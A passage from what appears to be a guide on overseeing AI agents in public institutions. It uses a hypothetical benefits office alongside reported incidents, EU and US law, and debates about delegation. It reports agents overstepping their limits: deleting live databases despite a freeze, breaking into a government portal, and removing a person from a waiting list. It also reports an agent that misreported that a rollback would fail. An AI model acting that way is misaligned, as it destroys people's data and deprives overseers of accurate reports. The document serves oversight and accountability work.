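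The office won't have all of this itself. The provider may hold the model's written reasoning and delete it on a schedule. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If the office discovers a fault after 14 days and takes another three weeks to ask for the records, the earliest ones may be gone. It should ask the provider to preserve them on the day it discovers the fault.

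Repairs can remove evidence too. OpenAI's rebuild of its overloaded service in July also cleared the messages that the agents had left there. The company could later reconstruct much of what had happened from other logs, but an office with less complete logs might not be able to.

Staff should next find out what can be undone, and the agent is a poor source for that. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's business, despite an explicit freeze on changes. The agent reported that it had deleted the data without permission. According to Lemkin, it also reported that a rollback (restoring an earlier version) wouldn't work, but when he tried one, it did. If he had believed the agent about the rollback, he might have abandoned recoverable data. Staff should check the backup itself, and keep it where the agent's account can't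 reach it.

Correcting an unplanned action may not return the people it affected to their earlier position. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore that person's place. The benefits office can withdraw the false deadline with a second letter, but some applicants will already have dropped their claims. Inviting them to apply again would put them at the back of the queue, so the office should reopen the old claims with their original dates.

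### Telling the people affected

Staff should contact all 47 recipients, including those who haven't complained. The message should come from a named caseworker, say that the deadline was false, explain what the office will do and give a direct telephone number. Staff can send it before the office knows the cause, because the cause doesn't affect an applicant's decision about whether to send her bank statements.

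OpenAI handled its disclosure to the Australian government badly. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the company's agents broke into a government health data portal in June. OpenAI discovered this in August and disclosed it on 10 September by email to a general government inbox. Albanese told the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that this was unacceptable. A message in a shared inbox may go unread for days, so a notice should go to a person who can act on it, and the sender should confirm that it arrived.

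On 16 September, OpenAI published rules for disclosing incidents, along with six further cases, the earliest from the previous October. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag a case, and that employees who want a case disclosed but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI will report cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, go on a slower track. OpenAI leans towards disclosure when an incident's significance is uncertain, and may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends.

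The slower track is understandable for publication, since details could expose a weakness that the third party hasn't yet fixed. But the third party should be told sooner, because it may need to change passwords or warn its users that day. The benefits office should set a short deadline for contacting those affected and a longer one for publishing an account. By 1 October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

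### Finding the cause

Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups, following methods that investigators use in aviation and other safety-critical fields. System factors apply to the agent in every job: its training data and feedback, learning method, standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular job, including an unclear task, a tool with too much access, or false information. Cognitive errors are visible failures in the agent's behaviour: overlooking something, misunderstanding it, choosing badly or carrying out a sound choice incorrectly. The term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

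The groups form a chain in which system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to the incident. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy used for testing. It used an access token issued for managing domain names, but the token also allowed its holder to delete live data.

The excessive access was a contextual factor, and so was the same token's access to the backups. A possible system factor is that the software around the model had no check for destructive commands, or had one that failed. The cognitive error is harder to identify. If the agent didn't recognise that its command would reach live data, it misunderstood the situation. If it did recognise this and went ahead, it made a bad decision. Clearer labels on the database might prevent the misunderstanding but not the bad decision.

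The agent's statement, "I violated every principle I was given", doesn't settle the matter, because the agent wrote it after the event. Reasoning written just before the command would be better evidence, although Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't always match what produced the action. A token with fewer permissions and a backup stored elsewhere would reduce the danger in either case, so PocketOS didn't need to answer this question before acting.

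In the benefits office, the false deadline might come from a new model version, a revised letter template, or a real deadline in another document that the agent applies to the wrong request. Staff can test these explanations by running the 47 files through a copy of the system that sends nothing. If the previous configuration produces no false deadlines and the current one reproduces most of the false deadlines, something in the update is probably responsible. Staff can then change one part at a time to find out which.

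The investigation also has to establish how far the problem extends, so staff should search every letter the agent has sent, including those from before the first complaint. OpenAI's search kept growing. Seetharaman and colleagues report that the company had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September and expected its log review to take months. Outside researchers had uncovered many of the known incidents, some of which the company had not noticed for months. Reuters had earlier reported that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged investigators from looking beyond the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI denies this. To avoid such a dispute, the office could let someone who won't have to answer for the findings decide how widely to search.

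### Changing the configuration and sharing the lesson

The office could instruct the agent not to invent deadlines, but a limit in software would be more reliable. For example, the agent could select the missing documents from a list while the letter template supplied the rest of the text. The office should test this change on closed cases and then try it in one branch before returning the permission to all ten. It should also keep the 47 files and test every later version on them.

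Other causes are beyond the office's control. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round missing or broken tools, which can reinforce the behaviour. A deployer can restrict such a model, but only the provider can change its training. The provider also needs to know about the false deadlines because other customers' systems may be producing them too. If 20 offices use the same configuration and each sends 3.3 such letters a day, each day's delay in warning them adds about 66 cases.

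Public databases are a slower way to share a lesson, and they depend heavily on the press. Wang and colleagues note that their sources may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism. Failures an organisation catches internally rarely appear. The false deadline probably wouldn't appear either, unless an applicant went to a newspaper. The office therefore can't use the counts in the taxonomy to judge which failures to expect most often.

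The entries also contain little information about causes. The AI Incident Database entry on Hugging Face, for example, gathers company statements and news articles. AI wrote the summary in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) and classified the event as an incident based on an article. That may be enough for counting incidents, but an engineer trying to prevent another deletion would need to know what the users had asked for and what access the agent had. Ezell and colleagues point out that a broad classification can put two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle in one category even if unexpected braking caused one and a misread stop sign caused the other.

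Wang and colleagues list the facts that neither of their databases records: how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it had taken since a person was last involved, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, and who was harmed. The office can report all of these for the false deadline without naming an applicant. It should also report the system's configuration, how staff discovered the fault, and how many days it lasted. Another office could use such a report to check its own letters the same day.

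## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

After the benefits office corrects the false ten-day deadlines, an applicant who lost a month's payments may want to know who was at fault. The provider never meant its agent to invent deadlines, and the director never asked for them. The caseworkers had no chance to stop the letters, because standard document requests go out without approval. People usually blame whoever intended the harm, ordered it or could have prevented it, and nobody here seems to have done so or been able to.

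Organisations struggled to assign responsibility long before AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them seems answerable for it. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that AI agents make the problem worse because they act faster than people can intervene and no single person controls everything that shapes their behaviour. They also object to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without an instruction at every step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for someone who can choose moral principles and answer for following them. An incident report that blames "autonomous behaviour" confuses the two meanings and draws attention away from the people who set the agent's permissions.

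Assigning responsibility can reasonably start with the person who decided that the agent could send 4,000 letters a month without anyone reading them first. Nobody at the office predicted the false deadlines, but that person could have expected some letters to be wrong, and can answer for how carefully they made the decision.

### Blaming the nearest person

The researcher M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person closest to a system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, while its makers and managers avoid blame. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

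Medsker and Virmani think that mandatory approval steps often have this effect. A required review gives a company both a legal defence and a reviewer to blame. Their main example is the outage at Amazon Web Services, which Amazon attributed to "user error". They argue that the engineer took the blame for something no human could have prevented. That goes too far, because someone could have given the engineer's role fewer permissions. But the engineer who started the agent may not have set those permissions, so the wrong person may still have been blamed.

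Medsker and Virmani list what a reviewer needs for real oversight: enough information about the proposed action, enough time to judge it, and a power to refuse that the software enforces. An institution can use the same list to decide whether blaming a reviewer is fair. Suppose a caseworker approves a wrongful refusal, and tests with planted errors have shown that the office's caseworkers catch 40% of them. A typical colleague would probably have missed this error too, so disciplining the caseworker is unfair and won't raise the catch rate. A manager who knew the catch rate and changed nothing bears more responsibility. Blaming the caseworker is fairer if they had time to read the letters but approved 40 of them in two minutes.

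### What the EU AI Act requires

If the benefits office is in the EU, its agent is probably a "high-risk" system, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for public benefits. The Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, but the office would be unwise to rely on it for an agent whose summaries can influence a refusal. Four articles of the Act matter most for oversight.

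| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
| 26, use | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs, inform the people it affects |
| 72, monitoring after sale | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, following a plan |
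| 73, serious incidents | Provider | Report to the national authority, normally within 15 days |

The office would deal most with Article 26. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The office would have to tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them, and tell its staff before introducing the system. It would have to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, so it could not delete them after 30 days. If it had reason to think that the system presented a risk even when used as instructed, it would have to suspend use and tell both the provider and the national authority.

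The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The false deadlines might count as a breach of fundamental rights protections if applicants lost benefits they were entitled to, but a lawyer could argue either way.

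*Article 73*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

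These limits apply to reports to regulators and are far too long to protect applicants. If the office discovered the false deadlines after 14 days, it could report them on day 29 and still be on time. By then, an agent that nobody had stopped would have sent about 97 false deadlines.

### When the duties apply

The EU has postponed many of these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed Articles 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, which include public benefits. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

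Sources disagree about when Article 73 starts to apply. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates. The Omnibus postpones only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, so formally they seem to apply already. This may have little practical effect, because both articles concern high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

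Providers are also still waiting for guidance. The Commission published draft guidance on incident reporting in September 2025 but had not published the final version by September 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans under Article 72, including an optional template.

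High-risk systems that enter service before the new rules apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that introduces its agent in 2026 could therefore have more than three and a half years to comply, unless the provider significantly redesigns the agent sooner. Providers often replace their models, so it will matter a great deal whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

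The office needs trained reviewers and usable logs from the first day, whatever the law requires.

### Where the duties fit agents badly

The EU wrote most of the AI Act before agents were common. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act treats an AI system as a fairly stable product with a known use, whereas an agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings, and can change after the sale.

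Critics call Article 14 of the EU AI Act naive for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. An emergency stop needs someone to specify in advance what should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to, and there is none after a disclosure to an employer. Both points are right, but Article 14 asks for oversight that is "appropriate and proportionate", which needn't mean watching every action. A provider could meet much of it by letting the office using the agent block some actions and require approval for others. However, evidence on approval fatigue suggests that reviewers may not be able to do what the law assumes.

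Gardhouse and colleagues also find the deployer's duties too light. On their reading, a provider must design and describe oversight measures, but nothing clearly obliges the deployer to implement them. This would be a serious gap, because the deployer decides what an agent can access. However, Article 26 requires deployers to take appropriate measures to use the system according to its instructions, and leaves them free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording seems to presuppose that deployers will implement them. A court may have to settle the question, but a provider can reduce the doubt by listing each measure in the instructions as a requirement.

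The problem of many hands complicates reporting. When a model, an email tool and the office's settings together produce a harmful letter, it may be hard to show which of them caused it. Article 73 partly allows for this, since it requires only a reasonable likelihood of a link between the AI system and the incident, and the first report can be incomplete. But the duty to report falls mainly on the provider, which will often learn about an incident only if the deployer tells it.

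The companies that make an agent's tools may be neither providers nor deployers under the Act. The Act relies mostly on contracts to make these companies share information, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. The Omnibus strengthened these provisions somewhat by allowing fines for breaches of the article on cooperation and supplier agreements.

An office can also become a provider without intending to. Suppose it buys a general-purpose office assistant and uses it to assess benefit claims. If that changes the assistant's intended purpose and makes it high-risk, the office takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then help, for example by supplying documentation and explaining known failures, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. An office that doesn't read the terms of service could miss this restriction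 and take on the provider's duties without the original provider's help.

Several authorities may be involved in supervision. If one company makes both the model and the agent, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises that company, while a national authority supervises the benefits office. When national authorities ask the AI Office to act, it has four months to say whether it will. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, across six units that also had many other tasks, and they doubt this is enough to oversee agents.

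The Act gives individuals no right to sue for a breach of its rules. They can complain to a national authority, ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, or sue under other laws. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the Act since July 2026. These actions may help a bank's customers more than people who apply for public benefits, because a benefits office is not normally a trader dealing with consumers.

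### Duties in the United States

No federal law in the United States sets comparable duties for AI in general. California and New York have passed incident-reporting laws, but they apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models, not to the institutions that use them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires those developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers to escape control. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027. A false deadline in a benefits letter falls far short of what either law requires developers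 to report.

Gardhouse and colleagues see an advantage in placing duties on the developer, because this avoids the difficulty of classifying an agent by its intended use. But both laws focus on large developers, so they might not cover a dangerous agent from a small company.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. President Trump and technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to hire their auditors before they know the standards. An audit of a developer may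 still help a benefits office if the results are public, but it can't cover permissions that the office sets itself.

Congress is considering several proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three that would create a federal regulator for the most advanced AI. One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would address the applicant's question about fault more directly than the reporting duties do, though it might weaken a deployer's incentive to restrict its agent.

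### Agency law and product liability

Older law offers some help to people harmed by an agent. Under the law of agency, a principal is legally responsible for what an agent does with the principal's permission, and for acts within the agent's "apparent authority", where the principal's own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. For example, an applicant who receives a deadline on the office's letterhead has no way of knowing that the office never authorised it.

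The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), however, treats computer programs as instruments of those who use them, not as agents. The result is much the same for the applicant, because a letter the office sends using a program still counts as the office's own. The difference matters more to the office, because a human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the principal, but an AI agent has no money and can't be sued. The office can therefore recover its losses only from the provider, and usually only if its contract with the provider allows it.

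An early ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but Air Canada refused to pay it. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument, held the company responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt C$812.

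The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, so the ruling is better evidence of how judges may reason than of what the law is. Medsker and Virmani point out that the case was unusually simple, with one identifiable victim, one false statement and a clear loss. The false deadlines are quite similar to this case, though a public office may have legal protections that an airline lacks. The benefits office's queue is very different, because when the 60-day rule closes an application that the agent left at the bottom, nobody has told the applicant anything false, and the applicant may never learn why it was closed.

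Product liability law allows an injured person to claim from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The EU's new product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

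The claimant still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, which is difficult when an AI system's workings are secret. Courts will be able to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. In judging whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to learn or acquire new features after the sale, so manufacturers have a weaker defence than before when they argue that the product did not behave that way when they sold it.

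The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss. A patient injured by a defective medical system may have a good claim, while an applicant who loses a month's benefits has none under the directive unless the loss also leads to harm it covers. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI under national rules on fault. For most applicants, then, an appeal to the benefits office or a court will be more useful than a claim against the software company.

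### The strike on a school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility between data, software and command. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

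Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault in the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

These statements don't necessarily contradict each other. If an old record listed the building as a military site, the software could have processed it exactly as designed. It could still have contributed to the deaths if it presented the target without showing how old the information was. If a human made the final decision, that person was the last who could have stopped the strike, but may not have seen the warnings or had time to check them. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every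 86 seconds. That rate is a reason to ask how long people spent on each target, though it doesn't answer the question, because many people presumably worked in parallel.

An investigation would need to establish the age and source of the record, what the screen showed, who received the warnings, and when each person gave approval. Without these facts, outsiders can't tell whether blaming the officer who approved the strike would be fair or make that officer a moral crumple zone. They also can't rule out a failure by Palantir, those who supplied the intelligence, or the commanders who set the pace.

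### Who answers for what in the benefits office

The benefits office can settle much of this before anything goes wrong. It should make one named person responsible for each part of oversight and give that person the authority to do it. A supervisor who is responsible for monitoring but needs the director's permission to suspend the agent may be unable to suspend it when the director is away. The same supervisor shouldn't also be responsible for how quickly the office processes claims, because suspending the agent would then count against them.

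Caseworkers are responsible for reading what they approve, provided they have the time and information they need, but not for the share of errors that the whole group catches, which depends on how managers organise the work.

An applicant should never have to find out whether the model, the letter template or a caseworker caused a mistake. The office wrote the letter, so it should put the mistake right first and argue with the provider afterwards. It will have a stronger case if the contract requires the provider to announce changes to the model, preserve records on request and pay for harm its product causes. A small office that can't negotiate such terms with a large provider should count the cost of putting mistakes right as part of the agent's price, and give the agent less authority if the office can't afford that cost.

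| Part of oversight | Who answers for it | What they must be able to do | What the provider should contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The director | Approve, narrow or withdraw each of the agent's permissions | Known failures, and notice before the model changes |
| Review | The head of casework | Limit the number of approvals per person and allow enough time for each | Approval requests that show the letter, the recipient and the evidence |
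| Monitoring | A supervisor with no targets for processing speed | See the full logs and suspend the agent without asking anyone | Its own monitoring data, and warnings about faults at other customers |
| Reporting | The compliance officer | Contact the provider and the regulator on the day of discovery | A named contact, preserved records, and any report the law requires of it |
| Redress | The head of appeals | Reopen claims with their original dates and pay what the office owes | Compensation to the office for faults in the product |

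## Deciding whether to widen, narrow or end the system's role

After a year of live use, the benefits office's head of casework asks the director to let the agent stop benefit payments without a caseworker's approval. Approval takes three days on average, and the office may pay people who no longer qualify while it waits. The director could agree in a short email, but the next request will seem just as reasonable, and a series of small extensions could give the agent a role that nobody would have approved as a whole.

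### A review with an expiry date

Each of the agent's permissions should lapse after six months unless the office renews it. Without an expiry date, the role continues by default and nobody has to justify it. The office should review the permissions sooner if there is a serious incident, a change in the law or a new configuration.

The director answers for the agent's authority and therefore makes the decision, but also has processing targets to meet, so the head of appeals and the supervisor who monitors the agent should both have to agree before it gets more authority. Either of them alone should be able to narrow its role, since the next review can reverse that. A charity that advises claimants could bring cases the office hasn't heard about. The provider should answer questions but shouldn't have a vote, because it earns more from a larger role.

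| Evidence | Supports a wider role | Calls for a narrower role or an end to it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's proposals before anyone corrects them | Fewer errors than caseworkers make on similar cases | More errors than at the last review, or errors nobody can explain |
| Outcomes for applicants | No group does worse than under the old process | Lasting harm to one group, even if the average improves |
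| Incidents and blocked attempts | Staff found the few faults quickly and reversed their effects | The same fault returns after a repair |
| Planted errors | Reviewers catch most of them at their normal workload | The catch rate falls, and more time doesn't restore it |
| A trial week without the agent | Urgent payments go out on time | Urgent payments are late |
| Full cost, including review and repairs | The agent saves money or time that applicants benefit from | The agent costs more than it saves |

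An agent's role can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. *From Fear to Framework* (2026) applies a theory of "human–AI co-agency" to public administration and other fields. It examines who initiates an action, how consequential the delegated decisions are, who can review them and who remains answerable. Suppose caseworkers rewrote 40% of the agent's draft refusals in January but only 5% in June. The agent's permissions haven't changed, but it now determines most of what applicants read. The drafts may have improved, or caseworkers may have stopped reading them closely. Reviewers should find out which, and openly approve the change if it is a good one.

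To end the role, staff have to switch the agent off, cancel its access tokens and scheduled jobs, and keep its logs for appeals. They also have to mark its summaries that remain in applicants' files so that nobody later mistakes them for a caseworker's work.

### What a clean record covers

Over the past six months, the agent proposed 600 payment stops, of which 30 (5%) were wrong. Caseworkers rejected 24 of these, so only six (1% of all proposals) took effect. The 1% rate depends on the caseworkers' checks as well as the agent, so the office would lose it by removing the approval step.

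Other people may also behave differently once the agent can act alone. A recipient's former partner who knows that a caseworker reads every proposal may not bother to send a false report that the recipient has a new job, but might try it if the report could stop the payment the same night. Six months of records from the old arrangement can't show how often this would happen.

A model update reopens the decision about the system's role because the old record describes a model the office no longer uses. A more capable model doesn't necessarily behave better, as AISI found with GPT-6 Astra. By the rule of three, the office needs 300 error-free proposals to put the new model's error rate below 1%, which takes three months at 100 proposals a month. If the provider replaces the model every two months, live use alone will never produce a long enough record.

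The office can ask for the right to keep a model version for a fixed period. It can also run the new version silently beside the old one before switching, and rerun the 600 proposals, since it now knows which were wrong. Until it has those results, any action the agent had begun to take alone should go back to a caseworker.

### When the office can no longer do without the agent

The agent drafts 20,000 letters and summaries a month. At six minutes each, that is 2,000 hours of work, or about 13 full-time jobs. Suppose the office has cut those jobs and can process only 3,500 of its 5,000 monthly applications without the agent. If a serious fault forces the office to stop the agent, and hiring and training replacements takes four months, 6,000 applications will pile up. If the new staff then raise capacity to 5,500 a month, clearing the backlog will take another year. The 60-day rule would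 close many of those applications before staff reached them. The director still has the authority to end the agent's role, but using it would do so much harm that the agent will probably stay.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is broader than the control over an operation that Manheim and Homewood describe. Control in this sense requires an ability to change the goals, a working cycle of observing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and parts whose goals fit those of the whole. By this definition, an office can fully control its agent and still lose control of its own work, because it can't pay people without the agent. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control in this way without any AI system gaining it, and with systems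 far below superintelligence. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Lost knowledge may be harder to replace than lost staff. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". In a benefits office, this could begin with the retirement of the last caseworker who remembers why a rule has an exception.

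The office needs enough staff to make urgent payments while it rebuilds, but it doesn't need to keep 13 spare people. It should test whether it has enough. Twice a year, each branch could work for a week without the agent, one branch at a time. This would show the office which tasks nobody remembers how to do, and any backlog would be small because a branch receives about 115 applications a week. The office should store letter templates and decision rules where staff can use them without the provider's software. If the provider plans to withdraw the agent or raise its price, the contract should give the office more notice than the time it needs to hire replacements.

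A second provider would help with an outage or a price rise, though not if both providers use the same model. It also wouldn't preserve the caseworkers' skills. If keeping staff in reserve takes 500 hours a month, the agent saves a net 1,500 hours, and the office should use that net figure when deciding whether to renew.

### Four views of AI's place in an institution

Some people would keep AI in narrow, reversible roles however well it performs. In his 30 October address to AI researchers, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), Pope Leo XIV said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. He also wants decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", in the English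 wording of Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

A narrow role limits the damage from failures nobody has thought of, which is its main advantage when the agent's behaviour isn't fully planned. But if the agent could safely approve simple claims in a day, making those applicants wait three weeks for a caseworker harms them, and that harm won't appear in any incident report. A narrow role isn't always safe, either, as the agent that sorted the office's queue showed even though it made only small, reversible changes.

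A second view is that a system should get more latitude as it proves reliable. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that supporters of this view cite driverless cars. They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. They are right to compare the system with the people it would replace rather than with perfection. If caseworkers working alone wrongly stop 7% of payments, an agent that wrongly stops 5% is worth considering.

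But the office's statistics will be less reliable than a car company's, because a crash is obvious at once, while a wrong refusal may come to light months later or never. Also, a stranger who judged claims more accurately than the caseworkers would still have no right to decide them, because accuracy alone doesn't entitle someone to use public authority.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a third view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They would rely on resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it, and on familiar safeguards such as audits, minimal permissions and fail-safes. Much of what a benefits office can do falls under these measures. For example, a working appeals process will correct a wrong decision whether an agent,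 a caseworker or a bad form caused it.

The forecast of slow adoption looks weaker in some fields than it did in 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Claude was already writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Resilience is useful at any speed of adoption, but fast adoption gives institutions less time to learn from mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect poorly controlled AI to make little business sense, which would give companies a commercial reason to control it. A benefits office lacks that incentive because its applicants can't go to a competitor.

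The fourth view treats AI systems as participants in shared governance. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI systems develop together and both sides benefit, while institutions keep the relationship reversible and open to challenge. He argues that obedience is too simple a goal because people's instructions can be incomplete or conflicting. The benefits office's queue is a good example, since the agent did exactly what its instructions required. His measure of successful coexistence is

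J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC

where S is safety, U is mutual usefulness, R is reversibility, D is bounded development and C is the risk of conflict. The Greek letters are weights. In his simulations, too little or too much governance could lead to domination, weak benefits that become locked in, or suppressed development.

The simulations show how Chakraborty's equations behave, but they contain no data from institutions. His formula adds its terms together, so a large enough gain in usefulness can make up for a loss of reversibility, which is how the office lost 13 jobs' worth of capacity. For an office that worries about dependence, reversibility would work better as a minimum that the office won't go below. It is also unclear what an agent gains from the relationship. Chakraborty lists things that AI systems need from people, such as energy, data and legal permission, but a system can need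 something to run without having an interest in it.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, call certain advanced AI systems a "fourth societal actor", beside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that laws written for products or platforms overlook the power such systems already have, for example over access to benefits, and they want checks and balances among all four actors. Their claim is about what the systems do and doesn't require them to be conscious or legal persons. The co-agency framework likewise keeps responsibility with institutions. In the benefits office, a review could treat the agent's notes about an obsolete form as evidence, but neither account would require giving the agent a vote.

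### Legal personhood and responsibility

Others propose rights or legal personhood for AI, and Leo XIV addressed these proposals. "Machines are tools, not persons," he told the researchers. He argued that granting AI legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave people who suffer harm to confront "a faceless entity".

The worry is realistic, since Air Canada tried to treat its chatbot as separately responsible. An applicant can already claim against the office that used the agent. Companies are legal persons too, and this helps the people they harm, because a company has assets and a court can order it to pay. A law could similarly require an AI system to carry insurance, but if the agent became liable in the office's place, the people who set its permissions would have less reason to be careful.

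The Pope considers a lack of institutions more urgent than a lack of principles. The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) quotes his call for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies. Granting the agent personhood would not provide any of these safeguards.

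### The November 2026 dispute over delegated decisions

By then, AI company leaders were arguing publicly about how many decisions people should hand to AI. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticised what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the force driving society. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on 18 November, noting that the views were his own.

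A week later, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and think this would often be right. She cited unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. Her article contrasted this with statements by rivals who hadn't named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's Sam Altman had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." The article also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they make them less well than AI would.

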